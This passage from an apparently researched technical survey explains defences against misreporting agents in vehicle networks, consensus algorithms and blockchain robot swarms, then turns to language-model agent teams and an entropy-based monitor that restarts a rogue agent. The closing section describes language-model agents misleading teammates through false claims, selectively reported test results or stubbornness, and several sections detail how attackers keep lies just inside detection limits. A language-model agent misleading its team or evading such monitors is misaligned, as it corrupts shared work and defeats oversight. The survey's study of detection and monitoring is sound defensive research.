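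Published standards cover reporting formats, activation codes and revocation lists for pseudonyms. Deletion commands and the authority's methods for weighing reports come from research projects, and 5GAA's severity ratings are only a proposal. A Chinese industry alliance has proposed that local authorities handle minor reports and that serious ones also go to a national authority.

Some V2X messages now travel through mobile networks and companies' servers instead of by direct radio, and 5GAA (2026) explains that these systems handle security, privacy and data quality differently. A server between the sender and the receivers can discard a misreporting car's messages before anyone gets them. This would protect every car that relies only on the server, unlike the FAA's filter, which leaves nearby pilots exposed. Cars that also receive the sender's direct broadcasts would still get the false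 messages, and the company running the server could learn a great deal about where each car goes.

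## Networked controllers: ignoring extreme values or cutting off the sender

A screening service, the FAA or a misbehaviour authority can judge a sender on behalf of everyone else, but many groups of machines have no such central body. Sensors that keep a common time, generators that share a load and drones that fly in formation may exchange values only with their neighbours, meaning the agents whose messages they receive. Each agent then has to protect itself. It can ignore the most extreme values in every round without deciding who is misreporting, or it can try to identify the neighbour that broke the rules and stop listening to it.

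### Agreement by repeated averaging

These groups often need to settle on one number, such as a time or a speed. The standard method is consensus, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values:

x_i(k+1) = Σ w_ij x_j(k)

Here x_i(k) is agent *i*'s value after *k* rounds, and the weights w_ij that it gives to itself and its neighbours add up to 1. If every agent follows the rule and the links connect the whole group, all the values converge to one number.

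An agent that never moves can drag the others to its own value. Suppose four agents all hear one another and give every value equal weight. Three start at 10, 11 and 12, and the fourth always sends 100. After one round the three sound agents hold 33.25, and each further round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. After ten rounds they hold about 95. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, note that one such "stubborn" agent is enough to steer a whole network. (A language model that won't change its answer can have a similar effect on a team.)

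The fourth agent could also lie only once. If it measured 11 but starts from 100 and then averages like the others, all four settle on 33.25. No check of its behaviour can detect this, because only that agent knows what it measured and it follows the rule from then on. Pirani and colleagues call this a fundamental limit on every distributed method in which agents depend on one another's data. The other agents can still limit how far a false starting value moves the result.

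### How W-MSR limits a false value

The best-known way to do this is W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. It requires a number F, the most misreporting neighbours that an agent expects to have. In each round, every sound agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
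3. It discards the F lowest values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

Suppose an agent holds 10, its neighbours send 9, 11, 12 and 100, and F is 1. The plain mean of all five values is 28.4. With W-MSR, the agent discards 100 and 9 and averages the remaining 10, 11 and 12 to get 11.

If at most F neighbours of each sound agent misreport, false values cannot push a sound agent outside the range of the sound agents' starting values. Only misreporting neighbours can send a value higher than every sound agent's. There are at most F such values, so step 2 discards them all. Step 3 likewise discards any values lower than every sound agent's. The remaining values all lie within the sound agents' range, so their average does too.

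A false value inside that range can still be included in the average. Suppose the fourth neighbour measured 9.5 but sends 11.5 instead of 100. The agent now discards 9 and 12, both reported truthfully, and averages 10, 11 and 11.5 to get 10.83. The true value would have given 10.17.

A false value can do more harm when the sound agents disagree more. If their thermometers agree to within half a degree, a false value can't move the result further than that, but it can move it a long way if their readings are widely spread. W-MSR also doesn't correct a bias that the sound agents share, because the whole range of their readings is then wrong.

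W-MSR never excludes an agent, so it cannot falsely exclude one, but it discards sound values in every round, even when nobody is misreporting. If only one sensor is close enough to a fire to report a high temperature, its neighbours will ignore that reading. In *How Physicality Enables Trust*, Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) distinguish between security, the ability to detect or prevent an attack, and resilience, the ability to overcome one. They point out that a system can sometimes be resilient without detecting the attacker, which is what W-MSR aims for.

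The operator has to choose F in advance. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, describe it as a level of caution based on past experience, possibly with a safety margin. If F is too low, the protection fails. With F at 1, an agent at 10 whose neighbours send 9, 11, 100 and 100 discards only one of the false values and moves to 40.3. If F is too high, the agent stops learning from its neighbours. With F at 3, the agent in the original example discards all four values and stays at 10.

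F is also a count of identities, so an attacker with several Sybil identities can exceed it using one machine. Gil and colleagues describe a physical defence for robots that identifies Sybil attacks from the direction radio signals come from. Swarms can also combine outlier rejection with a charge in tokens for each report, as the next section explains.

### Why a well-connected network can still fail to agree

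Discarding values can prevent agreement even when every agent is sound. Pirani and colleagues give the example of a network with two halves, in which every agent is linked to all the others in its half and to one partner in the other half. With 100 agents, an attacker would have to remove 50 to split this network. But if one half starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and F is 1, each agent discards its partner's value, the only one that differs from its own, and no agent ever changes its value.

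W-MSR requires a network property called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. In the example, no agent has more than one neighbour in the other half, so the network is only 1-robust.

A (2F + 1)-robust network is enough for agreement. In outline, the proof considers two groups, the sound agents with the highest value and those with the lowest. One of these groups contains an agent with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. At most F of those neighbours misreport, so if the agent has the highest value, at least F + 1 of them are sound and hold lower values. The agent discards at most F of the values below its own, so at least one lower value remains and pulls it down. If the agent has the lowest value instead, at least one higher value remains and pulls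 it up for the same reason.

A two-number version of the property, (r, s)-robustness, also counts the agents that have such links. It requires that, for any two groups that don't overlap, either every agent in one group has at least *r* neighbours outside it, or at least *s* agents across the two groups have at least *r* neighbours outside their own group. If the network contains at most F misreporting agents and *s* is F + 1, at least one of those *s* agents must be sound.

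The table gives the conditions for W-MSR under each attack model. The condition for Byzantine neighbours comes from Pirani and colleagues, and the other three come from *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2017). Here, a malicious agent, unlike a Byzantine one, sends every neighbour the same value.

| Limit on misreporting agents | Malicious agents | Byzantine agents |
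|---|---|---|
| At most F in the whole network | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient | (2F + 1)-robust: sufficient |
| At most F among each sound agent's neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust: sufficient | (2F + 1)-robust: sufficient |

The limit in the second row allows many more misreporting agents in total. A network of 1,000 agents might contain 50, provided no sound agent hears from more than F of them. Liao and colleagues also describe a limit set as a fraction of each agent's neighbours, which suits networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others.

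Robustness requires many links. Even a network of n agents in which every agent hears every other is only n/2-robust, rounded up, so W-MSR needs at least five agents to meet the (2F + 1) condition for one misreporting agent and at least 41 for ten. Usevitch and Panagou note that finding the robustness of an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast for every large network.

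Designers can avoid the calculation by building a network whose robustness they already know. Usevitch and Panagou studied a ring in which each agent hears the *k* agents before it, and proved that the ring is at least k/2-robust, rounded up, whatever its size. Each agent has to hear five others to meet the (2F + 1) condition for one misreporting neighbour, and 41 others to meet it for ten.

Moving robots can't maintain a fixed pattern of links. Pirani and colleagues report that a flock can still agree if the links that appear over each limited period together form a (2F + 1)-robust network. When there are too few links, agents can relay values for one another. Yuan and Ishii show that relaying lowers the required density of links, but a malicious agent can then falsify the values it relays as well as its own. One agent may produce several false values, so a receiver has to count how many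 agents could have produced the extreme values, not just the values themselves.

### Exact agreement and its limits

W-MSR brings values closer together, which is enough for a speed or a heading. Some decisions, such as whether to shut down a plant, require every sound agent to reach exactly the same answer. With up to F Byzantine agents, this is possible only if the network has at least 3F + 1 agents and a connectivity of at least 2F + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network, which equals the number of separate routes between the least well-connected pair of agents.

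The connectivity condition ensures that true copies of a message outnumber altered ones. If a message travels over 2F + 1 separate routes, F Byzantine agents can alter at most F copies, so at least F + 1 are true and the majority version is correct. With only 2F routes, the agents could alter half the copies, leaving no majority.

A network needs at least 3F + 1 agents to reach agreement when F of them may be Byzantine. This follows from a proof by Lamport and colleagues that three generals cannot agree if one of them may be a traitor. If 3F agents could agree despite F Byzantine ones, each of the three generals could simulate F agents, and the three could agree despite one traitor, which is impossible. A network therefore needs at least four agents to withstand one Byzantine agent and at least 31 to withstand ten.

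Both conditions assume that agents update at the same time. Yuan and Ishii note that if each agent follows a fixed rule but updates on its own schedule, even one misbehaving agent can make exact agreement impossible. This is one reason engineers often settle for approximate agreement.

If misreporting agents have to broadcast the same value to everyone, a connectivity of 2F + 1 is enough for each agent to work out every starting value exactly. Pirani and colleagues give an example with six agents, in which agent 4 adds −8 and then −12 to its updates. Agent 1 looks for a faulty agent that could explain the values it has seen, and finds that agent 4 could. But agent 6 is connected to agent 2 by only two separate routes, and a fault in either agent 4 or agent 5 would explain the values it has seen equally well.

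This method can identify the culprits as well as correct the result, but each agent has to know the whole network and test every possible set of culprits. With 100 agents and three culprits, there are 161,700 possible sets. Liao and colleagues consider it impractical to identify every attacker in a large distributed system, partly because the agents would have to process so much information.

### Checking a neighbour's arithmetic

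An agent can check its neighbours much more easily if they share the inputs to their calculations. In *Resilient Average Consensus* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2022), each agent broadcasts its new value together with the neighbours' values that went into it. The receiver can then repeat the calculation using this two-hop information, meaning data from its neighbours' neighbours.

Suppose agent B holds 10 and updates by averaging its own value with those of its two neighbours, A at 12 and C at 8. Its new value should be 10. If it broadcasts 15 and quotes its neighbours' values correctly, both can detect that the result is wrong by 5. If it reports that C sent 23, the average really is 15 and A detects no error. But C receives the same broadcast and can compare the reported 23 with the 8 it actually sent.

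This check needs no declared error, because the correct answer follows from the quoted numbers and the residual should be zero apart from rounding. It covers only the arithmetic, so if B's starting value was false, correct calculations from it will still pass.

The check also fails if C colludes with B, because C does not report the false quotation and A has no way to discover it. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that no two misbehaving agents are neighbours, which they consider reasonable when such agents are rare. But an attacker who can choose which agents to take over would probably choose neighbours.

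A Byzantine B could escape detection without help. It could tell A that its own value is 15 and that C sent 23, and tell C that its own value is 10 and that C sent 8. Each message passes the receiver's check, so A and C would have to compare messages to find the lie. Zheng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents broadcast the same message to all their neighbours.

### Undoing a false value's influence

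By the time an agent detects a misreporting neighbour, false values may have spread through the network, and cutting off the sender doesn't remove them. Zheng and colleagues want the agents to end up with the exact average of their starting values, so they have the neighbours compensate for the damage.

With suitable weights, averaging moves value between agents but leaves the total unchanged, and their method relies on this. When B adds 5 to its value, the total rises by 5. If B quoted its neighbours correctly, A and C both detect the error and each subtract 2.5 from their values. If B misquoted C, C subtracts the whole 5, which is its one-third weight multiplied by the difference between 23 and 8.

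If the neighbours also cut B off, they need another correction. Suppose B started at 10 and holds 7 when they exclude it. Once they have compensated for its errors, the other agents' total is still 3 higher than at the start, so A and C each subtract 1.5. The remaining agents then settle on the average of their own starting values. This also removes the effect of a false starting value from B, but only if B does something else that gets it caught.

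An agent's neighbours decide whether to exclude it by comparing its error with a limit that shrinks over time. In a simulation with ten agents, the limit started at 5 and fell by 10% a step. A malicious agent kept adding errors of up to 0.5 in either direction. The limit fell below 0.5 at step 22, and the neighbours cut the agent off at step 24. A faulty agent's error also started at 0.5 but shrank faster than the limit, so the neighbours compensated for it and kept the agent.

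This rule is loose at first and very strict later. By step 100 the limit is about 0.00013. At that point the rule excludes a sound agent that makes a single error of 0.001, although it would have allowed an error thousands of times larger at the start. A limit that stopped shrinking at the size of ordinary computing errors would avoid this, but the final average would be slightly less exact.

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with MSR, the older method that W-MSR extends. The true average of the nine remaining agents was 1.1517. Over 1,000 runs from the same starting values, their method gave a mean of 1.1517 and MSR gave 1.0841, about 6% too low. A version for unreliable links, tested with links that worked 80% of the time, gave a mean of 1.1330, but its results had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a single run could easily be further from the true average than MSR's mean.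 The advantage matters for tasks that need the exact average, but not for drones that only have to agree on a heading, since they can use any value in the sound range.

Compensation also creates a loophole. A compensating agent departs from the averaging rule, just as a misreporting agent does, so it sets a flag in its messages to show that it has found a misbehaving neighbour. Its own neighbours stop checking it while the flag is set. To prevent abuse, the scheme limits how quickly a compensation may change. Zheng and colleagues assume that a malicious agent either can't change its flag or doesn't know this limit. An attacker who controls an agent's software could probably change the flag and find out the limit.

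### When exclusion splits the network

Detection generally works on sparser networks than W-MSR, but the agents that remain after an exclusion must still be able to reach one another. Zheng and colleagues assume they can. In *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a ten-agent network where this assumption fails. Agents 1 and 9 began sending false values at step 120. Removing agent 9 disconnected two sound agents, 7 and 10, from the other sound agents. A detection method that relied on the original links then failed to bring the sound agents to agreement.

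An attacker who knows the layout can try to cause this by taking over an agent that connects parts of the network, so that the defence splits the network when it cuts that agent off.

Gao and colleagues let the remaining agents build new links. Each agent has a list of candidate neighbours but uses only some at a time. When a two-hop check exposes a misreporting agent, the others remove it from their lists and choose again. One sound agent becomes the root, and every agent gets a score calculated from the remaining candidate links. Each agent except the root then listens to at least one candidate with a lower score than its own. Because scores fall at each step along these links, every such path ends at the root, so no sound agent is cut off.

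The candidate links have to form an (F + 1)-robust network. Each sound agent can lose at most F candidates to attackers, so the remaining network is at least 1-robust, which keeps it connected. In the simulation, F was 2 and the candidate network was 3-robust. The agents reached agreement after the first attack. At step 400, the attackers switched to agents 4 and 9. Excluding agent 4 would then have disconnected agents 2 and 10, but the agents reached agreement again.

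On the original links, W-MSR stopped the values from converging when Gao and colleagues switched it on at step 80, before any agent had misreported. With F at 2, the method needs a 5-robust network, the most robust that ten agents can form, but these links formed only a 1-robust one. When F is 2, an agent with only one or two neighbours discards everything they send, so its own value never changes.

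The comparison is somewhat unfair to W-MSR, which had to use the original links while the other method could also use links held in reserve. If the agents had used all the candidate links at once, W-MSR could have withstood one attacker among each agent's neighbours, but with no guarantee against two. The choice between the methods depends on whether agents can make new links when needed, which is often possible for radios within range of one another but usually not for controllers joined by cables.

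The rebuilding method also depends on reliable detection. The agents broadcast the names of any misbehaving agents they detect, so they need signed evidence to guard against false accusations, as V2X networks do. Agents can save bandwidth by listening to only one neighbour each, but then they have nothing to compare that neighbour's value with.

### Agents that recover

Gao and colleagues exclude agents permanently. Agent 1 stopped attacking at step 400 but stayed excluded, so three of the ten agents were excluded by the end, although only two were attacking at any one time. If attackers can keep moving from agent to agent, permanent exclusion gradually removes agents that are now reliable.

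Wang, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents*, studied attackers that move from agent to agent. An agent recovers when its attacker leaves, perhaps because an operator or an automatic timer restarts the agent, but it may still hold a false value in memory. Whether it can detect that it was attacked depends on the system.

Ordinary MSR methods fail here because an agent always keeps its own value. Suppose a recovered agent holds 100, its neighbours send 9, 10, 11 and 12, and F is 1. The agent discards only the 9, because no neighbour sent a value above 100. It then averages the rest with its own 100 and gets 33.25. Wang and colleagues have each agent treat its own value like any other, so this agent would discard both 100 and 9 and move to 11, the mean of the remaining values.

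The agents also have to discard more values. If F attackers all move at once, the F agents they just left may still hold false values while the F agents they move to start misreporting, so up to 2F values can be false in the same round. Discarding more values requires a denser network.

An agent that knows it was attacked can make this easier by discarding its own value and starting again from its neighbours' values. Wang and colleagues found that the network needs fewer links if such an agent waits longer before acting as a regular member. During the wait, however, the other agents can't use its values or relay messages through it.

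Before an agent is readmitted, it therefore has to clear any values it saved during the attack, in addition to having its software repaired or the attacker removed. It should also listen before it sends. A consensus agent calculates each value from the last one, so an old error can survive the repair. An aircraft that leaves the FAA's list doesn't have this problem, because it measures its position afresh every second.

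Neighbours could also test an excluded agent before readmitting it. They could keep sending it their values and check its calculations without using the results, much as the FAA monitors a verification flight while filtering the aircraft's reports. A long run of correct updates would show that the agent follows the rule again, but not that its sensor is accurate. Unless someone has tested the sensor separately, the agent should rejoin with a value calculated from its neighbours' values.

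## Robot swarms: making agents pay to report

A robot swarm can limit a misreporting member by charging for every report and refunding the charge only if the report agrees with the others. A robot whose reports keep disagreeing runs out of money and can no longer report, even though no other robot has identified it or cut it off.

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested this with up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots drive at random over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on what share of the floor is white, which is 25%. Each robot reads the colour beneath it once a second and estimates the share by dividing its white readings by its total readings. Some robots are Byzantine and report false estimates.

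### How the contract works

The robots pay in tokens, and a blockchain records who owns them. This is a shared ledger of which every robot keeps a copy, and robots update one another's copies when they come within 10 cm. They add new entries in blocks, at least 15 seconds apart, and a robot that has added one has to wait while others add theirs, so a minority cannot write the record alone. The ledger prevents a robot from spending the same token twice. It also contains a smart contract, a program that every robot runs on the same data, so the swarm needs no central computer to judge reports. The contract works as follows:

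1. At blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two, each robot can claim an allowance of 20 tokens.
2. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate, and does so whenever it can afford to.
3. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it completes a round. In the first round, it averages them all to get the swarm's estimate, *m*.
4. In each later round, it rejects every estimate *z* for which |z − m| > δ, where *m* comes from the round before and δ is a fixed threshold. The average of the remaining estimates becomes the new *m*.
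5. The sender of each accepted estimate gets its 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens paid for the rejected ones.
6. The swarm has converged when there have been at least three rounds and *m* has changed by less than 0.2% since the last one.

For example, if the contract accepts 13 estimates and rejects 3, it divides 120 tokens among the 13 senders, who gain about 9.2 each.

Strobel and colleagues give the threshold δ as 0.2, or 20 percentage points, but *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, gives 0.1 for the same rule. Only 0.1 fits the published results. If 9 of 24 robots report 0% and the rest report 25%, the first average is 15.6%. A threshold of 10 points rejects the false reports, whereas a threshold of 20 points would accept them in every round and leave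 the swarm's estimate 9.4 points too low, far more than the error in the experiments.

### Two robots' balances

Suppose again that 9 of the 24 robots always report 0%, that the others report exactly 25%, and that δ is 0.1. By block 2 every robot has 40 tokens and pays for a report. The contract rejects nothing in the first round, so assume that it refunds everyone. All the robots then report again. The honest reports are 9.4 points from the first average and pass, while the false ones are 15.6 points away and fail. The nine faulty robots lose 360 tokens in total, and each of the 15 honest robots gains 24.

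A faulty robot now needs two more allowances before it can report again, and it loses those tokens in the same way. The table shows the balances after every second allowance, once the contract has settled all the reports.

| Block of the latest allowance | Honest robot, on average | Faulty robot before its next report | Faulty robot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | 128 | 40 | 0 |
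| 32 | 192 | 40 | 0 |
| 128 | 256 | 40 | 0 |

An honest robot gets its payment back each time, so it can keep reporting between allowances. In ten-hour simulations, each faulty robot sent about five reports in the first hour and about two in the next nine hours.

The contract evaluates only reports, so it never has to determine whether a robot is faulty. A robot that runs out of tokens is excluded because it can't pay for another report. Exclusion is therefore never final, and a repaired robot can start reporting again after at most two allowances, without an inspection or a vote. But the allowances become steadily rarer. A robot that runs out of tokens just after block 1,024 can't afford another report until block 4,096, which takes almost 13 hours even if every block arrives on time.

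### Results with real and simulated robots

Strobel and colleagues tested swarms of 24 robots in which 0, 3, 6 or 9 always reported 0%, running each setup five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. A robot that is stuck on a black tile or has a loose sensor would produce this fault. With no faulty robots, the scheme was almost as accurate as a plain average of all the robots' estimates, with a median error of 0.6 percentage points compared with 0.5. With nine faulty robots, its median error stayed below 2.2 points, while the error of the plain average rose roughly in line with the number of faulty robots.

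A plain average is easy to beat, because each false report of 0% lowers it by about one point. A median would have been a harder test. With nine reports of 0% and 15 near 25%, the median falls among the honest reports, and it needs no tokens. Unlike a median, the scheme makes false reports rarer over time and gives the robots an incentive to be accurate.

Convergence took longer with more faulty robots because the contract accepted fewer estimates in the same time. Results were similar in simulations where the Byzantine robots randomly reported either 0% or 100%, and in those where they reported a random value between 0% and 100%. A robot that picks any value with equal chance is within 10 points of the truth one time in five, so it loses most of its payments. The reports that the contract accepts from it do little harm.

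The method also worked in larger swarms. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below 3 points. When the floor area grew in proportion to the number of robots, going from 8 robots to 120 less than doubled the time to converge. Strobel and colleagues also simulated one ten-hour run for each swarm size, and the estimate hardly changed after the first hour. With 120 robots, the ledger grew to 73.6 MB, which is small for a robot with a 16 GB memory card.

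### False reports just inside the limit

None of these Byzantine robots tried to evade the outlier rule, although any robot in the swarm can read it. An attacker could look up *m* and report a value 9 points below it. The contract would accept the report and refund the payment every time, so the attacker would never run out of tokens.

If attackers send a fraction *f* of the reports and honest robots report 25% on average, the swarm's estimate settles at

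m = 25 − 9f/(1 − f)

With 9 attackers among 24 robots, the formula gives 19.6%, an error of 5.4 points. Strobel and colleagues expected the damage to be limited while attackers are a minority, and the formula supports this. But once attackers send more than about 53% of the reports, accurate estimates are more than 10 points from *m*, so the contract rejects them and the attackers can push *m* down towards zero.

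Zakir and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated swarm that began with eight reliable robots and gained a Byzantine one every two minutes. The swarm still found the right answer when the Byzantine robots always reported 0%, but they pulled its estimate towards zero when they reported 9 percentage points below the current value.

Strobel and colleagues suggest a defence in which each robot first submits a hash of its estimate and reveals the number only after enough others have submitted hashes of theirs. This would stop a robot from copying reports within a round, but not this attack, because the attacker only needs the previous round's *m*, which the swarm must be able to read to use the result.

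### The penalty on honest robots with unusual readings

The contract penalizes any report that is far from the average, even an honest one. In one run with 24 robots, 2 of the 18 honest ones earned far fewer tokens than the others because they had sent inaccurate estimates early on, after only a few readings. This is a mild form of false exclusion. One run isn't enough to tell how common it is, but a rough calculation suggests the risk is real. With 60 independent readings, about 5% of honest estimates would be more than 10 points from the truth. The true share is probably higher, since successive readings often come from the same tile. After ten minutes of independent readings, almost none would be that far off.

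Faulty robots make the problem worse by shifting the average that the contract compares other reports with. In the example with nine faulty robots, the second round accepts values between 5.6% and 25.6%. An honest robot that reports 26% therefore loses its 40 tokens, even though the true value is 25%. If honest estimates scatter evenly around 25%, the contract could reject nearly half of them in that round. The next average would be closer to 25%, so most of these robots would pass from then on, once they had saved enough tokens to report again.

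The experiments avoided a more lasting version of this problem by scattering the white tiles at random, so every part of the floor looked much the same. When Zakir and colleagues grouped the tiles into black and white regions, final estimates varied widely even in a swarm of 12 honest robots, because a robot that had spent most of its time in a white corner had seen more white tiles than the others. Such a robot may have the information most likely to correct the swarm's estimate, and the contract would make it pay for reporting.

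Declaring an error with each estimate would help here. The contract treats an estimate based on ten readings the same as one based on a thousand, because the report does not include the number of readings. If it did, the contract could allow early estimates a wider margin and give them less weight. A robot could still misstate the number, and even an honest count would not show that all the readings came from one corner.

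### Letting robots join and voting them out

Strobel and colleagues fixed the membership before each run. If anyone could register, an attacker with 100 Sybil identities would collect 100 allowances. Strobel and colleagues propose giving newcomers no allowance. Instead, a member would vouch for a newcomer and give it tokens in return for a share of its rewards. The member would lose those tokens if the newcomer misreported. An attacker's robots could still vouch for one another, but they would risk losing their tokens. The experiments did not test this proposal.

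The rule also depends heavily on who is in the swarm at the start. Zakir and colleagues simulated a swarm of eight in which half the robots were Byzantine and only honest ones joined later. The Byzantine robots drove the early estimate towards zero, and the newcomers could not correct it because the contract treated them as outliers. Under the payment rule, the honest newcomers' tokens would go to the robots that had misled the swarm.

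Zakir and colleagues therefore replaced the outlier rule with a vote. Each robot checks the others' recent estimates with its own test and submits a list of suspects. Because the tests are private, attackers don't know what limit they need to stay within. After five blocks, the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. A newcomer may vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid estimates, and the simulations compared requirements of one and ten.

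The longer wait worked better in all three experiments. In one, pairs of Byzantine robots kept joining a sound swarm of 12, and two more arrived for every robot removed. They made up as much as 80% of the swarm even with the longer wait, and 100% with the shorter one. During the last 15 minutes, when no more joined, their share fell below a third with the longer wait but stayed high with the shorter one. (Real robots were tried only once in each setting, in swarms of eight, with broadly similar results.)

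The vote also removed many honest robots, particularly when the attackers stayed close to the average. One reason is that the test treats nearly identical estimates from three or more robots as a sign of collusion. Honest estimates also become more alike as they improve, so the test may wrongly flag honest robots as they become more accurate. In the experiment with continual attackers, each wrongful removal also let in two more attackers.

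### Paying to vote on a claim

In *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*, Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues had robots vote on claims instead of comparing each report with a running average. Their simulated robots search for food sources and report the coordinates. The contract groups nearby reports into a proposal, and other robots drive there and vote on whether there is food. To vote, a robot must deposit a third of its tokens. Once the deposits on a proposal reach two thirds of the maximum the whole swarm could deposit, the side with more tokens wins and shares the losers' deposits equally.

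The voting method suits an honest robot with an unusual observation much better than the contract in the tile experiment, which would have rejected its report as an outlier. If only one robot has found a food source, its report starts a new proposal and others go to check it. However, checking takes effort. With 15 robots looking for one food source, W-MSR, which discards extreme values, needed only 10 to 15 observations, and the voting method needed more. But the voting method's error did not grow as the number of malicious robots rose from zero to five, while W-MSR's did.

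Zhao and colleagues suggest that a robot's token balance can also distinguish faults from malice. In a swarm of 14 faulty robots and one malicious one, robots with mild faults gained tokens, while the malicious robot gradually lost almost all of its tokens. But that robot lied consistently, and one that lied only when it mattered would probably have a balance like a slightly faulty robot's.

In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried a similar scheme on 12 real robots that had to agree on the colour of a marked panel. Up to four of them attacked together by voting for the wrong panels, refusing to vote, doing both, or blocking the other robots' view. The swarm rejected every false proposal in these trials, which ended at the first agreement. Agreement took longer when there were more attackers, and four could form a wall in front of the panel. Such a wall is hard to punish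 with tokens because it makes honest robots miss the panel or misread its colour.

The scheme also creates new tokens for the winning side after each vote, so robots that refuse to vote own a shrinking share of the total. In longer simulations, the average time to reach agreement fell from 6 to 3.7 minutes after about five agreements, as most of the attackers' tokens passed to the other robots.

Attackers can also gain tokens. The four attackers began with a third of all tokens, the most the method can withstand, so one honest robot's mistake could give them a majority. In 5 of the 400 long simulations, they ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. Pacheco and colleagues left these runs out of their graphs because they fall outside the conditions the system was designed for. These runs still matter to potential users because they show that the contract rewards whichever side wins, so a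 wrong decision gives attackers more weight in the next vote.

Rewarding agreement also encourages copying. Pacheco and colleagues warn that a robot could wait for the most trusted members to report and then repeat their reports. It would earn tokens without measuring anything, and its copy would count as independent support. Hiding the votes until voting closes works better against copying than against the attack on the tile contract, because a copier needs to see the current reports.

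Pacheco and colleagues chose not to exclude faulty robots because fault detectors make mistakes. A robot that keeps losing votes has less and less influence but can earn it back. If it deposits a third of its current tokens on each vote, ten losses in a row would leave it with less than 2% of its original tokens, assuming it received none in the meantime.

### A market for directions

Robots can also sell reports to one another. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2022) simulates 25 robots that carry items from a food site to a nest. The robots have no GPS and gradually lose track of where they are, so they need directions from robots that have visited a site more recently. When one robot gave directions that were wrong by 90 degrees, the others collected about half as many items.

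In the simplest defence, sceptical buyers used new directions only if these were close to their own or a second robot confirmed them. With one saboteur, this nearly doubled the honest robots' haul. Without one, it reduced the haul, because robots that had drifted off course had to wait longer for a correction.

The market adds a financial penalty. A seller gets nothing until the buyer has delivered an item to the nest. The buyer then keeps half the reward, and the contract divides the other half among everyone who sold the buyer directions on that trip. Sellers get a larger share if their directions were within 30 degrees of many others. A single saboteur ended up with about 3% of the swarm's wealth, compared with an equal share of 4%. The gap narrowed as the number of saboteurs grew.

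Van Calck and colleagues widened it by requiring sellers to put down a deposit, which the contract shares out together with the reward. Saboteurs then lost money on their sales, but carrying items earned them more than they lost, so the market made them poorer without excluding them. This is a weakness if the aim is to stop false reports. The tile contract avoids it because its robots' only other income is the shrinking allowance.

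The market with deposits did not visibly outperform scepticism alone when there was one saboteur, but it did when there were three. Wealth also reflected honest errors, as honest robots that drifted more tended to be poorer. The correlation between drift and wealth was −0.54 without saboteurs and −0.64 with five. A buyer could use a seller's wealth as a rough guide to its accuracy, though the simulations did not test this.

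As with the tile contract, a fixed limit lets smaller lies pass. Directions that are wrong by 25 degrees are within the 30-degree limit, so they count as agreeing with correct ones and the seller is paid in full, but a buyer that follows them for 100 m ends up 43 m from the food. In the simulations, saboteurs that stayed within the limit slightly reduced the amount of food the swarm collected.

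## Teams of language models: finding the agent that misleads the others

Language-model agents report in sentences, whereas a robot in the tile experiment reports a single number that the swarm can compare with its running average. In a typical team, a program keeps a shared transcript, which each agent reads on its turn before adding a message for the others. One agent may search the web, another write code and a third check the answer. Each relies on the transcript for whatever it did not find out itself, so one false statement can affect every later step.

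### Why a message is harder to check than a position

Suppose an agent writes, "The supplier sells the pump for $40, down from $55 in March, so we should order by Friday." If the March price was actually $45, that claim is off by $10, the current price is correct, and the advice has no numerical value to check. The message as a whole therefore has no residual, and it doesn't include a declared error either. Discarding the message to keep out the wrong March price would also lose the correct current price.

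A message can also mislead without containing anything false, as when an agent runs ten tests and reports only the three that passed. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of agent teams, that truthful reports can steer a group towards a false belief.

They also point out that summaries can lose a claim's origin. An aircraft sends its address with every position report, but after three agents have summarized one another, the claim "the pump costs $40" may no longer include who looked it up or where. A later reader then cannot tell whether one agent found the price or three found it independently.

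### Watching for uncertainty before an agent acts

One way around these problems is to ignore what the message claims and look at how sure the agent was when it wrote it. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a model playing a guessing game gives one suspect a 97% probability and another 3%, the entropy is 0.19 bits. If it divides the probability evenly among four suspects, the entropy is 2 bits.

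Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, used entropy and two related statistics to catch an agent before its mistake ended the task. In their main test, one agent knows what a culprit looks like and another knows what ten suspects look like. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent names a suspect, which ends the game whether or not the choice is right. A monitor runs alongside:

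1. At each turn, it reads the probabilities at the points where the agent names a suspect, and keeps the highest value of each statistic.
2. A classifier trained on 210 finished games uses these values and the turn number to estimate the team's chance of winning.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program clears the channel and restarts the game. It does this once or twice at most.

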